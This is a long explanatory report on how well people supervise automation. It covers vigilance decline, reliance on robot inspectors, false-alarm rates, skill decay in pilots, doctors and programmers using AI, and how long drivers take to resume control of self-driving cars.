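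The scores depended a good deal on who gave them. Two researchers assessed each task, and about a fifth of the time they gave opposite answers and settled the disagreement by discussion. Irons and colleagues also warn against just adding up points, since one strong ethical reason to keep a person in charge could outweigh everything else. Their list has no separate entry for the effort of checking or the time to intervene.

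Those two considerations can be combined with four that it does cover: risk, skill, human value and how far tasks depend on one another. The resulting set of six criteria is shorter, but it is a synthesis rather than an established scale. This report will test it against the experience of drivers, pilots, translators, musicians and athletes. The table applies the criteria to two contrasting tasks.

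| Criterion | A task is easier to hand over if | Drafting a reply that someone will read before sending | Keeping a car in its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification cost | Checking takes little time or expertise | Easy: a minute's reading, if the sender knows the facts | Hard: each glance is quick, but the driver has to keep looking |
| Time to intervene | People can correct an error before it does harm | Easy: nothing happens until the sender approves | Hard: there may be only a second or two |
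| Cost and reversibility of error | Errors are cheap and people can undo them | Easy: the sender can correct the draft | Hard: a crash can kill |
| Separation from other tasks | The rest of the work doesn't depend on how this part is done | Mixed: a good reply may need facts only the sender knows | Mixed: steering depends on speed and on other traffic |
| Practice for the remaining tasks | Doing it teaches little that the person still needs | Mixed: routine replies keep the sender informed | Hard: steering is practice for taking over |
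| Value of human involvement | Nobody minds whether a person does it | Mixed: it matters for condolences but not for appointments | Easy: few passengers mind who steers |

A rough calculation explains the score for time. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, with 0.9 metres on each side. If it drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it reaches the line in 1.8 seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, it travels about 55 metres in that time. By Bainbridge's test, 1.8 seconds is too short for a driver to diagnose anything, so the driver needs either a practised reaction or an automatic response.

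Lane keeping is harder to hand over safely than letter writing, even though carmakers sold lane-keeping systems years before software could write a passable letter.

The criteria also affect one another. The effort of checking output hardly matters when errors are trivial, as when software chooses background music, but it matters a great deal in a bottleneck task, where one undetected error can spoil the whole product. A short time to intervene can rule out human supervision even if the task meets all the other criteria.

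Most of these scores depend as much on how the work is set up as on the task itself. If the software sent its replies without waiting for approval, the sender would discover a mistake only after the recipient had read it. If a car could reliably detect its own failures and pull over safely, its driver would no longer need to react within two seconds.

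## How well can people watch a machine that rarely fails?

A driver with less than two seconds to react must already be paying attention when the car starts to drift. Radar operators in the Second World War similarly had to stay ready for signals that rarely came.

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines. He imitated their work in the laboratory with a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, which observers had to report. Over a two-hour watch, the observers' accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. They define vigilance as the ability to monitor surroundings and detect rare but critical events. Most later experiments have found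 the same early drop.

Mackworth's observers had no automation to rely on, so their decline in vigilance had nothing to do with trusting a machine. Such a decline is therefore different from complacency and from being out of the loop, although all three can lead to the same accident. Suppose a controller keeps a furnace at a steady temperature while an operator watches the gauge. If the operator has been watching for an hour and misses a jump in the needle, vigilance has declined. If the operator has hardly glanced at the gauge all morning because the controller has never gone wrong, the operator may be complacent. If the operator responds to the jump at once but doesn't know that the controller has been cutting the fuel supply for the past hour, the operator is out of the loop.

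It can be reasonable to check a reliable machine less often. If a check takes a minute and the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, people spend nearly 17 hours checking for every error they find. That much checking makes sense for parachutes but not for a music playlist. The right amount of monitoring depends on how much harm a failure would do as well as how often failures occur, so counting how often a supervisor looks away isn't enough to show complacency.

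### What declines during a long watch

A detection rate can fall for more than one reason, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*. Observers may lose sensitivity, meaning they become less able to tell a double jump from a single one. They may also become more cautious and report a double jump only when they are more certain of it.

False alarms help show whether an observer who detects fewer signals has become less sensitive to them or more cautious about reporting them. Suppose an observer detects 80% of signals at the start of a watch and 60% an hour later. If the share of ordinary events they wrongly report also falls, from 10% to 3%, then on the usual statistical assumptions their sensitivity has not changed and they have only become more cautious. If that share stays at 10%, their sensitivity has fallen. Many vigilance experiments produce too few false alarms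 for this calculation to be reliable.

Researchers began to analyse the decline this way in the early 1960s (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*), and they still disagree about the answer. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an analysis that found lower sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses of attention, but later studies with the same method confirmed only the greater caution and the lapses. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) cites new work by McCarley and colleagues that also found no change in sensitivity.

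The remedy depends on why people miss signals. A larger or brighter signal helps people who can no longer tell it from the background. People who have become cautious about reporting might miss fewer signals if their employer asked them to report doubtful cases too, though they would also raise more false alarms. Neither change helps much when someone's attention has lapsed completely.

Researchers also disagree about why attention declines. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* contrasts theories of overload, in which constant watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them, with theories of underload, in which the task is so undemanding that people respond automatically and their minds wander. Other researchers think attention depends on whether people decide the task is worth the effort. In experiments that Lupiáñez and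 colleagues review, attention declined less in people who were more motivated or interested, which is hard to explain if they had simply run out of resources. Cognitive ability may also matter. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that regular feedback on performance reduced the decline by an amount that depended on people's cognitive ability.

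### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

People sometimes put less effort into a task when they share it with others, which psychologists call social loafing. *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this also happens when the partner is a robot.

Researchers asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards, which took about 90 minutes. The images were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record where each person looked and for how long. Some students worked alone. The others saw boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. In fact, the researchers had chosen the marks in advance. They marked all 72 defects correctly in the first three quarters of the session and left five of the 24 unmarked in the last quarter.

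Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups searched for about the same time and uncovered about the same area, close to 90% of each image, and both said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot paid less attention to what the square revealed as they moved it over the boards.

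The experiment did not measure mental effort, so this explanation is an inference from the missed defects. The students working alone had also practised finding defects throughout the session, which may have helped them. The statistical evidence is modest, because the difference was significant only when tested in the predicted direction. Testing in both directions would have put it slightly outside the conventional limit.

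Even with less attentive students, the robot was a great help. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if the students left its marks in place, each student and the robot together found about 94, or 98%. Students working alone found about 80%. Because of reduced attention, each pair missed roughly one more defect in 96, which is a small loss unless that defect is dangerous. But an employer can't assume that people check as carefully after a robot as they would alone, and might not notice the difference by watching them, since they appear just as busy.

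### Does more automation make failures worse?

In the circuit-board experiment, people either had a robot or didn't. Designers can also choose a degree of automation in between. Many researchers expect that automating more of a task improves performance while the machine works but makes it worse when the machine fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

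They had tested the idea in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Because few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, the researchers ranked the conditions from worst to best and measured how closely the ranking followed the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with a higher rank, and −1 that it always went with a lower one.

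| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation improved routine work and made it feel somewhat easier, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over when the automation failed. The effect during breakdowns varied widely. More automation worsened performance in five of the nine experiments, hardly changed it in three and improved it in one.

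The penalty seemed greatest when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it, plausibly because people who choose an action themselves have to keep track of what is going on. If so, designers worried about whether people can take over after a breakdown should leave some decisions to them. But the evidence for such a threshold is weak, because only two of the experiments that compared automation on either side of it measured performance after a breakdown.

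Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such results could predict what happens in complex work. They then tested the trade-off with licensed nuclear operators and reported the results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019).

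The operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. They followed a procedure either by hand or with software that carried out varying amounts of it. During the procedure, a pressure relief valve failed to close. Crews with more automation were more aware of the situation, whereas under the lumberjack effect they should have been less aware and worse at dealing with the valve. The study also did not find the expected effects on workload or on handling the failure.

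Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the tool itself fails. They argued that the valve had failed while the software was still working as intended, and that software designed for managing faults might well help crews in that situation. The distinction is fair in theory but less clear in a control room. The software could not continue the procedure with the valve open, so the crew lost its help just as they would have if the software had broken down.

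Their criticism of the awareness measure is stronger. After each session, the operators rated how important various readings had been. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what they need to know in an emergency. The operators' own ratings also conflicted with the study's findings, since they reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight, partly because people may dislike unfamiliar software.

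The study also had only eight crews and did not measure routine performance. If more automation had slowed six of the eight crews, a simplified calculation shows that chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in seven. The researchers could not have told a real effect of that kind from luck.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios, which gave the test more statistical power, and again found no effect on response time or performance. The debate resumed in 2024, partly over whether a stuck valve could still surprise crews who had faced one in scenario after scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the fault had not become routine, because some crews never found the solution.

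Researchers have not settled whether the trade-off holds for trained crews, or for which kinds of failure. The trade-off is a reasonable first assumption for an untested system, but the evidence is too weak to treat it as a law, and the simulator results are too limited to dismiss it. Both sides want more experiments in realistic settings.

Laboratory experiments have trouble reproducing rare failures. If a machine fails once in 10,000 hours, a person who supervises it for 2,000 hours a year will see a failure about every five years. Participants in an experiment usually see several within an hour or two. People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, so most experiments probably understate how hard it is to notice a failure after years without one.

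### Keeping the final decision

If choosing an action keeps people alert, a designer might automate everything up to the decision and leave the decision to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) tried this with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to follow a flight path, watch a panel of lights and gauges, and destroy targets on the ground. They always did the first two tasks by hand. In the partial condition, the computer found and identified the targets, and the pilot decided when to release the weapon. In the full condition, the computer also released the weapon.

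Pilots responded to changes on the panel, a separate task from targeting, in 3.28 seconds on average when targeting was partly automated and they kept the decision about weapons, compared with 3.81 seconds when targeting was fully automated. But they followed the flight path more accurately with full automation. Their monitoring in the two automated conditions did not differ significantly from their monitoring when they did all three tasks by hand.

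Part of the half-second difference may come from the experiment's design. Pilots in the full condition knew they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, so they had to keep count while they watched the panel. The difference was also barely statistically significant. Hancock notes that there were few pilots, with uneven experience of automation, and that the trials were short. Each automated trial lasted six minutes, far less than the half-hour in which Mackworth's observers lost most of their accuracy. The results somewhat support leaving the last step to the pilot, but they cannot show whether it would keep anyone alert through a long flight.

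### When most alarms are false

People are poor at watching for rare events, so an obvious remedy is to have a machine detect them and sound an alarm, which alerts even people who have stopped looking. But alarms also have a weakness, because the faults are rare.

Suppose one case in 1,000 contains a fault. An alarm detects 80% of the faults and also goes off in 5% of the cases without one. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

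| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No fault | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms, about 1.6%, are real. The alarm is right about most cases, but so many cases have no fault that false alarms on even a small share of them far outnumber the real ones.

A supervisor who investigates 20 alarms has a 73% chance of finding no fault. If each investigation takes two minutes, they spend about two hours for every fault they find. Before long they may stop trusting the alarms and dismiss them without a proper look, and they will be right 98% of the time. They may also come to trust the system when no alarm sounds, because only about one in 4,700 of those cases contains a fault. But those cases include a fifth of all faults.

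A more sensitive alarm would hardly help, because only 2% of alarms would be real even if it detected every fault. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would raise the figure to 14%, but designers often do this by making the alarm less sensitive, so it misses more faults. They could also run a different test on every case that sets off the alarm. If this test was as accurate as the alarm and made its mistakes independently, about 20% of the alarms it confirmed would be real, but the two tests together would catch only 64 of the 100 faults.

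It is acceptable for most alarms to be false if a false alarm does little harm and a missed fault could be a disaster. Most people put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast. But false alarms do more harm when a supervisor gets a hundred alarms a day, because checking each one leaves less time for the next.

### What clearer displays can add

An alarm warns people that something may be wrong, but it often doesn't show what is wrong or what the automation has been doing about it. An operator who is out of the loop needs this information to take over. NASA teaching material recommends making automation more transparent, so that people can follow what it is doing, to reduce the harm when it fails. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the display should also make the automation's behaviour clear when it is working as designed, because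 a crew that misunderstands this behaviour can have an accident. An alarm for broken equipment would not go off in such a case.

How much displays help in practice is less certain. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that better displays reduced the effects of a breakdown, although it included too few experiments to rule this out. A display also helps only if people take in what they see. In a study by Sarter and colleagues, most pilots looked at the indicator for the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. Cymek and colleagues compare this with their own results for circuit-board inspectors, who also had the information in front of them.

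Displays are most useful to someone who has already noticed a problem and is trying to understand it. They can show an operator that the furnace controller has been cutting the fuel for an hour, but they cannot restore the operator's ability to run the furnace by hand if it has been lost through lack of practice.

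## Does supervising a machine wear away the skill to do so?

Three kinds of operator might handle a furnace emergency badly, for different reasons. An operator who is out of the loop lacks only information about the furnace's current state, and can catch up in minutes by reading the displays. An operator with skill decay, who used to run the furnace by hand but hasn't done so for years, may need weeks of practice to do it well again. An operator who has only ever watched the controller never acquired the skill and has to learn the job from the beginning.

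Bainbridge expected operators' unused skills to deteriorate. Researchers have tested this mostly on airline pilots, who learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising an autopilot.

### What pilots forget

Some flying skills last much longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, working out where the aircraft was and recognising when something was wrong.

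Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether years of automated flight erode airline pilots' skills in the way that not flying does. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

The pilots controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to steer turned off. As they approached the airport area with both off, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds and 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot. These differences were not statistically significant.

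The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to break off the approach by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they made mistakes because they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

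Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. Twelve of the 16 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude when the altimeter was faulty.

About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in these errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their navigation skills unless they follow what the computer is doing. But a pilot who is easily distracted might navigate badly even with plenty of practice. The researchers also had no earlier scores for these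 pilots, so they could tell which skills were weak but not how far each had declined.

Skill at manual control may be less durable than these results imply. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand and measured how far they strayed from the ideal path. Random selection matters because volunteers may be unusually confident in their flying. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

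A related experiment, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, gives an idea of how large the difference can be. It compared two extreme groups:

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
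| Strayed outside licensing limits | 26% | 7% |

The captains had over four times the experience but made about a fifth as many landings. They were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of practice. The larger experiment partly solves this problem because it included captains and first officers from both kinds of fleet. In that experiment, fleet was the strongest predictor.

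The two lines of research are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being 10 knots too fast, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured smaller deviations that are not dangerous. Pilots' hand control seems to decline without practice, and their navigation and fault-finding seem to decline more. Automation is only part of the cause, since long-haul pilots would land less often than short-haul pilots even if they flew every mile by hand.

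### Doctors who used AI to find growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

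The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

In this observational study, the researchers compared what happened before and after without controlling what else changed. The later patients were younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The earlier examinations took place mainly in autumn and the later ones in winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical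 reasoning, lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends among the possible explanations. A comparison with similar clinics that had not adopted the software would have helped to rule these out.

Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors who often have its help might look less carefully without it, much as the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot seem to have paid less attention. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over 28 years, so reduced effort seems at least as likely. This matters because a reminder might restore effort, while lost skill would need retraining.

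A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI software, while they used it and after it was removed. The experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients beforehand and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. The less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients beforehand, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no sign that this group had gained or lost skill.

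The Norwegian result weakens the case for skill decay in colonoscopy but does not overturn the Polish one. The software had not improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate, so they may never have come to rely on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The Polish rate also included adenomas of any size, whereas the Norwegian measure would not have shown a decline limited to finding very small ones. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, also calls that study's results a reassuring signal.

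There is even less evidence about office work. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) point out that research on automation has mostly dealt with physical control, often in emergencies. They question how far its findings apply to people who process orders or invoices.

### Skills that beginners never acquire

Experienced pilots and doctors learned their jobs before the machine arrived, but a beginner who starts with the machine may never learn what they know. Shen and Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a library of ready-made code new to all of them. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for complete solutions, and the other half had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

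The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower, out of 27, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that people need to supervise an AI programmer. One likely reason is that the AI group had less practice, since the typical programmer ran into one error with AI, compared with three without it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

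| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
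| Repeatedly had it find or fix faults | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These averages imply that people without AI scored roughly two thirds, about the same as those who asked the AI only about concepts. So people can learn while using AI if they still work out the answer or make sure they understand it. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores.

The programmers chose how to use the AI, so the table doesn't prove that a particular method works. People who ask why code works may be more curious to begin with, and the highest-scoring group had only two people. The evidence for the overall difference is stronger because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to AI or no AI at random. But the study covered only one hour with a chat assistant, and some of the programmers might have learned Trio properly later if their job had required it. Shen and Tamkin expect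 a larger effect with AI agents that write whole programs, since these require even less of the user, but they did not test this.

Other research finds that the way people use AI matters. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI more when access cost less, and those who asked for help did worse once the help was gone. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a website that does not prevent AI use and compared their records with entry to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit the idea that the contests admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it in place of practice. Both kinds of user can produce the same work with AI, so an employer who sees only that work cannot tell them apart.

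Nobody knows how common it is for supervising a machine to wear away the skill to do so. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and records of AI use, which cover huge numbers of people, don't show what those people have learned. The paper concludes that the evidence so far does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

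### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

An organisation can let skills fade without being careless. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff use an automated checker to look for errors. Staff lose some of their skill in each period unless they practise or train, and both cost money. The organisation foresees this loss and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total costs, including the harm from missed errors.

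Suppose, as a simplified example, that a practised reviewer catches half of the errors the checker misses. If the checker finds 60 errors in 100, the reviewer finds 20 more. If the checker improves and finds 98, the reviewer finds only one more. Keeping the reviewer in practice might be justified to catch 20 errors but not to catch one. Yet if the checker stopped working, the same practised reviewer would catch 50 errors in 100.

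Gan and Gan's model works on the same principle but makes more realistic assumptions about how people combine their own judgement with the checker's. They illustrate it with three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each has gone a long time without a failure when its checker stops working.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
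|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Staff with the best checker do no routine practice and only a little training. When the checker fails, they find barely a fifth of the errors, and they need ten periods of rebuilding to almost catch up with staff at the organisation that had the worst checker.

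The best checker is still the best choice over a long run of working and failed periods. An organisation that has it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for one with the worst checker. During failures alone, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the one with the worst. Whether the overall rate matters more than the rate during failures depends on the work. A magazine would probably accept a week of many misprints in return for fewer over the year, but a blood bank could not accept a week of mislabelled blood.

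Such an organisation could set a minimum, for example that staff must always be able to find half of the errors without the checker. In the illustration, this raises the total costs of the organisation with the best checker by about 15%, but they are still a third lower than those of the organisation with the intermediate checker. It can therefore afford both the better machine and the practice. But it may have little reason to pay for the practice if other people suffer from the errors. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm finds 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

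All these figures come from assumed costs and rates of forgetting, so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it is. The effect also requires the checker and the person to be partly interchangeable. A checker whose clues only an expert could interpret might instead make human skill more valuable.

### How much skill to keep in reserve

If an organisation retrains people only once the machine fails, the training takes time to have an effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill people need at the start to last until it does. Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill in each period, and new training has no effect for four periods. People who start at exactly 1 are skilled enough in the first period, but fall to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three.

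To still be at 1 in the fourth period, after three losses of 10%, they have to start higher:

starting skill × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so starting skill = 1 ÷ 0.729 = 1.372

They therefore need a reserve of about 37% above the required level. If they lost 20% per period, they would have to start at 1.95 times that level. At the original rate of loss, 1.11 times would be enough if training took effect after two periods instead of four. The reserve can also be smaller if working by hand during the failure keeps people in practice, or if newly trained staff are due to arrive.

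In this calculation, skill is a score based on how well people find errors without the machine, so hiring 37% more people with faded skills would not provide the reserve. An organisation can measure the score by planting known errors among correct cases. The organisation also has to count false alarms, because someone who rejected every case would find every error.

Another protection, besides a reserve, is to accept more false alarms while the machine is out of action. In the illustration, the least practised staff would find 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% if they wrongly rejected 20% of correct cases instead of 5%. If the work can wait until the machine is back, a reserve may be unnecessary.

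### Making people practise

Some regulators make practice compulsory. Gan and Gan summarise the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a practical test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary.

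The rule for American airline pilots is less demanding. It requires three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. The long-haul captains in the 57-pilot experiment were landing about ten times in 90 days, and a quarter of them still strayed outside licensing limits. The rule also doesn't require pilots to practise navigation or fault-finding, the skills that were weakest in Casner and colleagues' simulator tests.

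In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to find out how often they did so. Counting hours would not be enough, because practice has to resemble the emergency. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who had sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others, possibly because their training covered only a few familiar faults.

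Another way to provide practice is to give each person more machines. If each machine needs help about once every five years, someone supervising 50 would help about ten times a year. Steve Waldman suggests this in a comment on Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation*. The essay's author replies that it could work if machines signal when they need help, but that nobody can continuously watch an unlimited number of them. It would also fail if many machines needed help at once.

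### When a lost skill does no harm

All this practice would be pointless if the machine could handle every case that a trained person could. Few people can start a car with a hand crank, and that makes nobody less safe. On this view, people should let such skills go and do something more useful.

The argument is sound when its condition holds, but the condition is strict. The machine's breakdowns also count as cases, so something other than a person must be able to take over when it stops. A machine that does better than people on average may still fail in cases that a trained person would find easy, so a better average isn't enough to meet the condition.

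Losing skill can be acceptable even before the machine reaches that point. Suppose a machine handles 900 of 1,000 cases a year, and a well-practised person mishandles 5% of the other 100, or five cases. A better machine leaves only one case a year, but the person is now so out of practice that they have an 80% chance of mishandling it. The expected number of mishandled cases still falls from 5 to 0.8. The change does harm only if the remaining case is more than about six times as serious as those the person used to mishandle, which it could well be, since the last cases left to people are often emergencies.

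The transition can also look safer than it is. The first people to supervise a new machine usually learned the job without it, as Macroresilience points out. Their successors may have only ever supervised, so good results in the early years may depend on skills that nobody is replacing. If the machine then turns out to be less capable than expected, going back is difficult because few people can still do the work by hand, and automating even more can look like the better option.

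Employers could prevent this by continuing to train beginners in the work itself, but AI may be removing the junior jobs in which they used to learn. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, propose apprenticeships in which beginners use AI under the guidance of experienced people, so that they develop their own judgement. Employers in many occupations could organise this, but it would be harder for ordinary drivers, who have no employer to train them and no simulator to practise in. Most people who supervise a self-driving car today have driven by hand for years, but in twenty years many of the people supervising one may hardly have driven by hand at all.

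## What happens when drivers supervise their cars?

A car that steers itself may need a driver who watches the road constantly, a driver who can look away until the car alerts them to take over, or no driver at all. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a society of engineers, sorts cars into six levels by what the person and the automation are each expected to do. The easiest way to follow the levels is to ask who has to notice a problem and who has to respond to it.

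| Level | What the car does | Who must notice a problem? | Who must respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, warns or brakes in an emergency | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Car | Driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Car | Car |
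| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Car | Car |

The driver's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, sums up Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the system drives, and the person only has to be available to take over on request. The one exception, according to an SAE International presentation, is that a Level 3 driver still has to respond to some failures of the vehicle itself, such as a broken steering part.

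A car's automation level describes who is responsible for safety and indicates little about how well the car drives. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an advanced Level 2 car might be practically indistinguishable from a driverless taxi, but is still Level 2 because the manufacturer makes a human supervisor responsible for safety. Level 2 systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise are widely available. Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

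### Taking back the wheel

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 110 kilometres an hour while the driver reads a message. A lorry has broken down ahead, and the car sounds an alarm. Before taking control, the driver has to notice the alarm, look up, realise that the lorry isn't moving, and decide whether to brake or change lanes. The car covers about 31 metres every second, so if all this takes five seconds, it travels about 150 metres.

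*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. The time ran from the alarm, or from the hazard if there was no alarm, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels 83 metres. The car would need roughly another 67 metres to stop under hard braking, for a total of about 150 metres.

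Some circumstances made drivers a good deal slower:

| Circumstance | Added time | Added distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Alert is only visual, without sound or vibration | 1.41 s | 43 m |
| Driver is holding a device | 1.33 s | 41 m |
| Driver's eyes were closed | 1.19 s | 36 m |
| First takeover in the experiment, compared with the second | 1.00 s | 31 m |
| Other traffic is present | 0.49 s | 15 m |

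The figures for visual alerts, closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a first takeover matters a great deal outside the laboratory, because a driver who rarely has to take over may be doing so for the first time.

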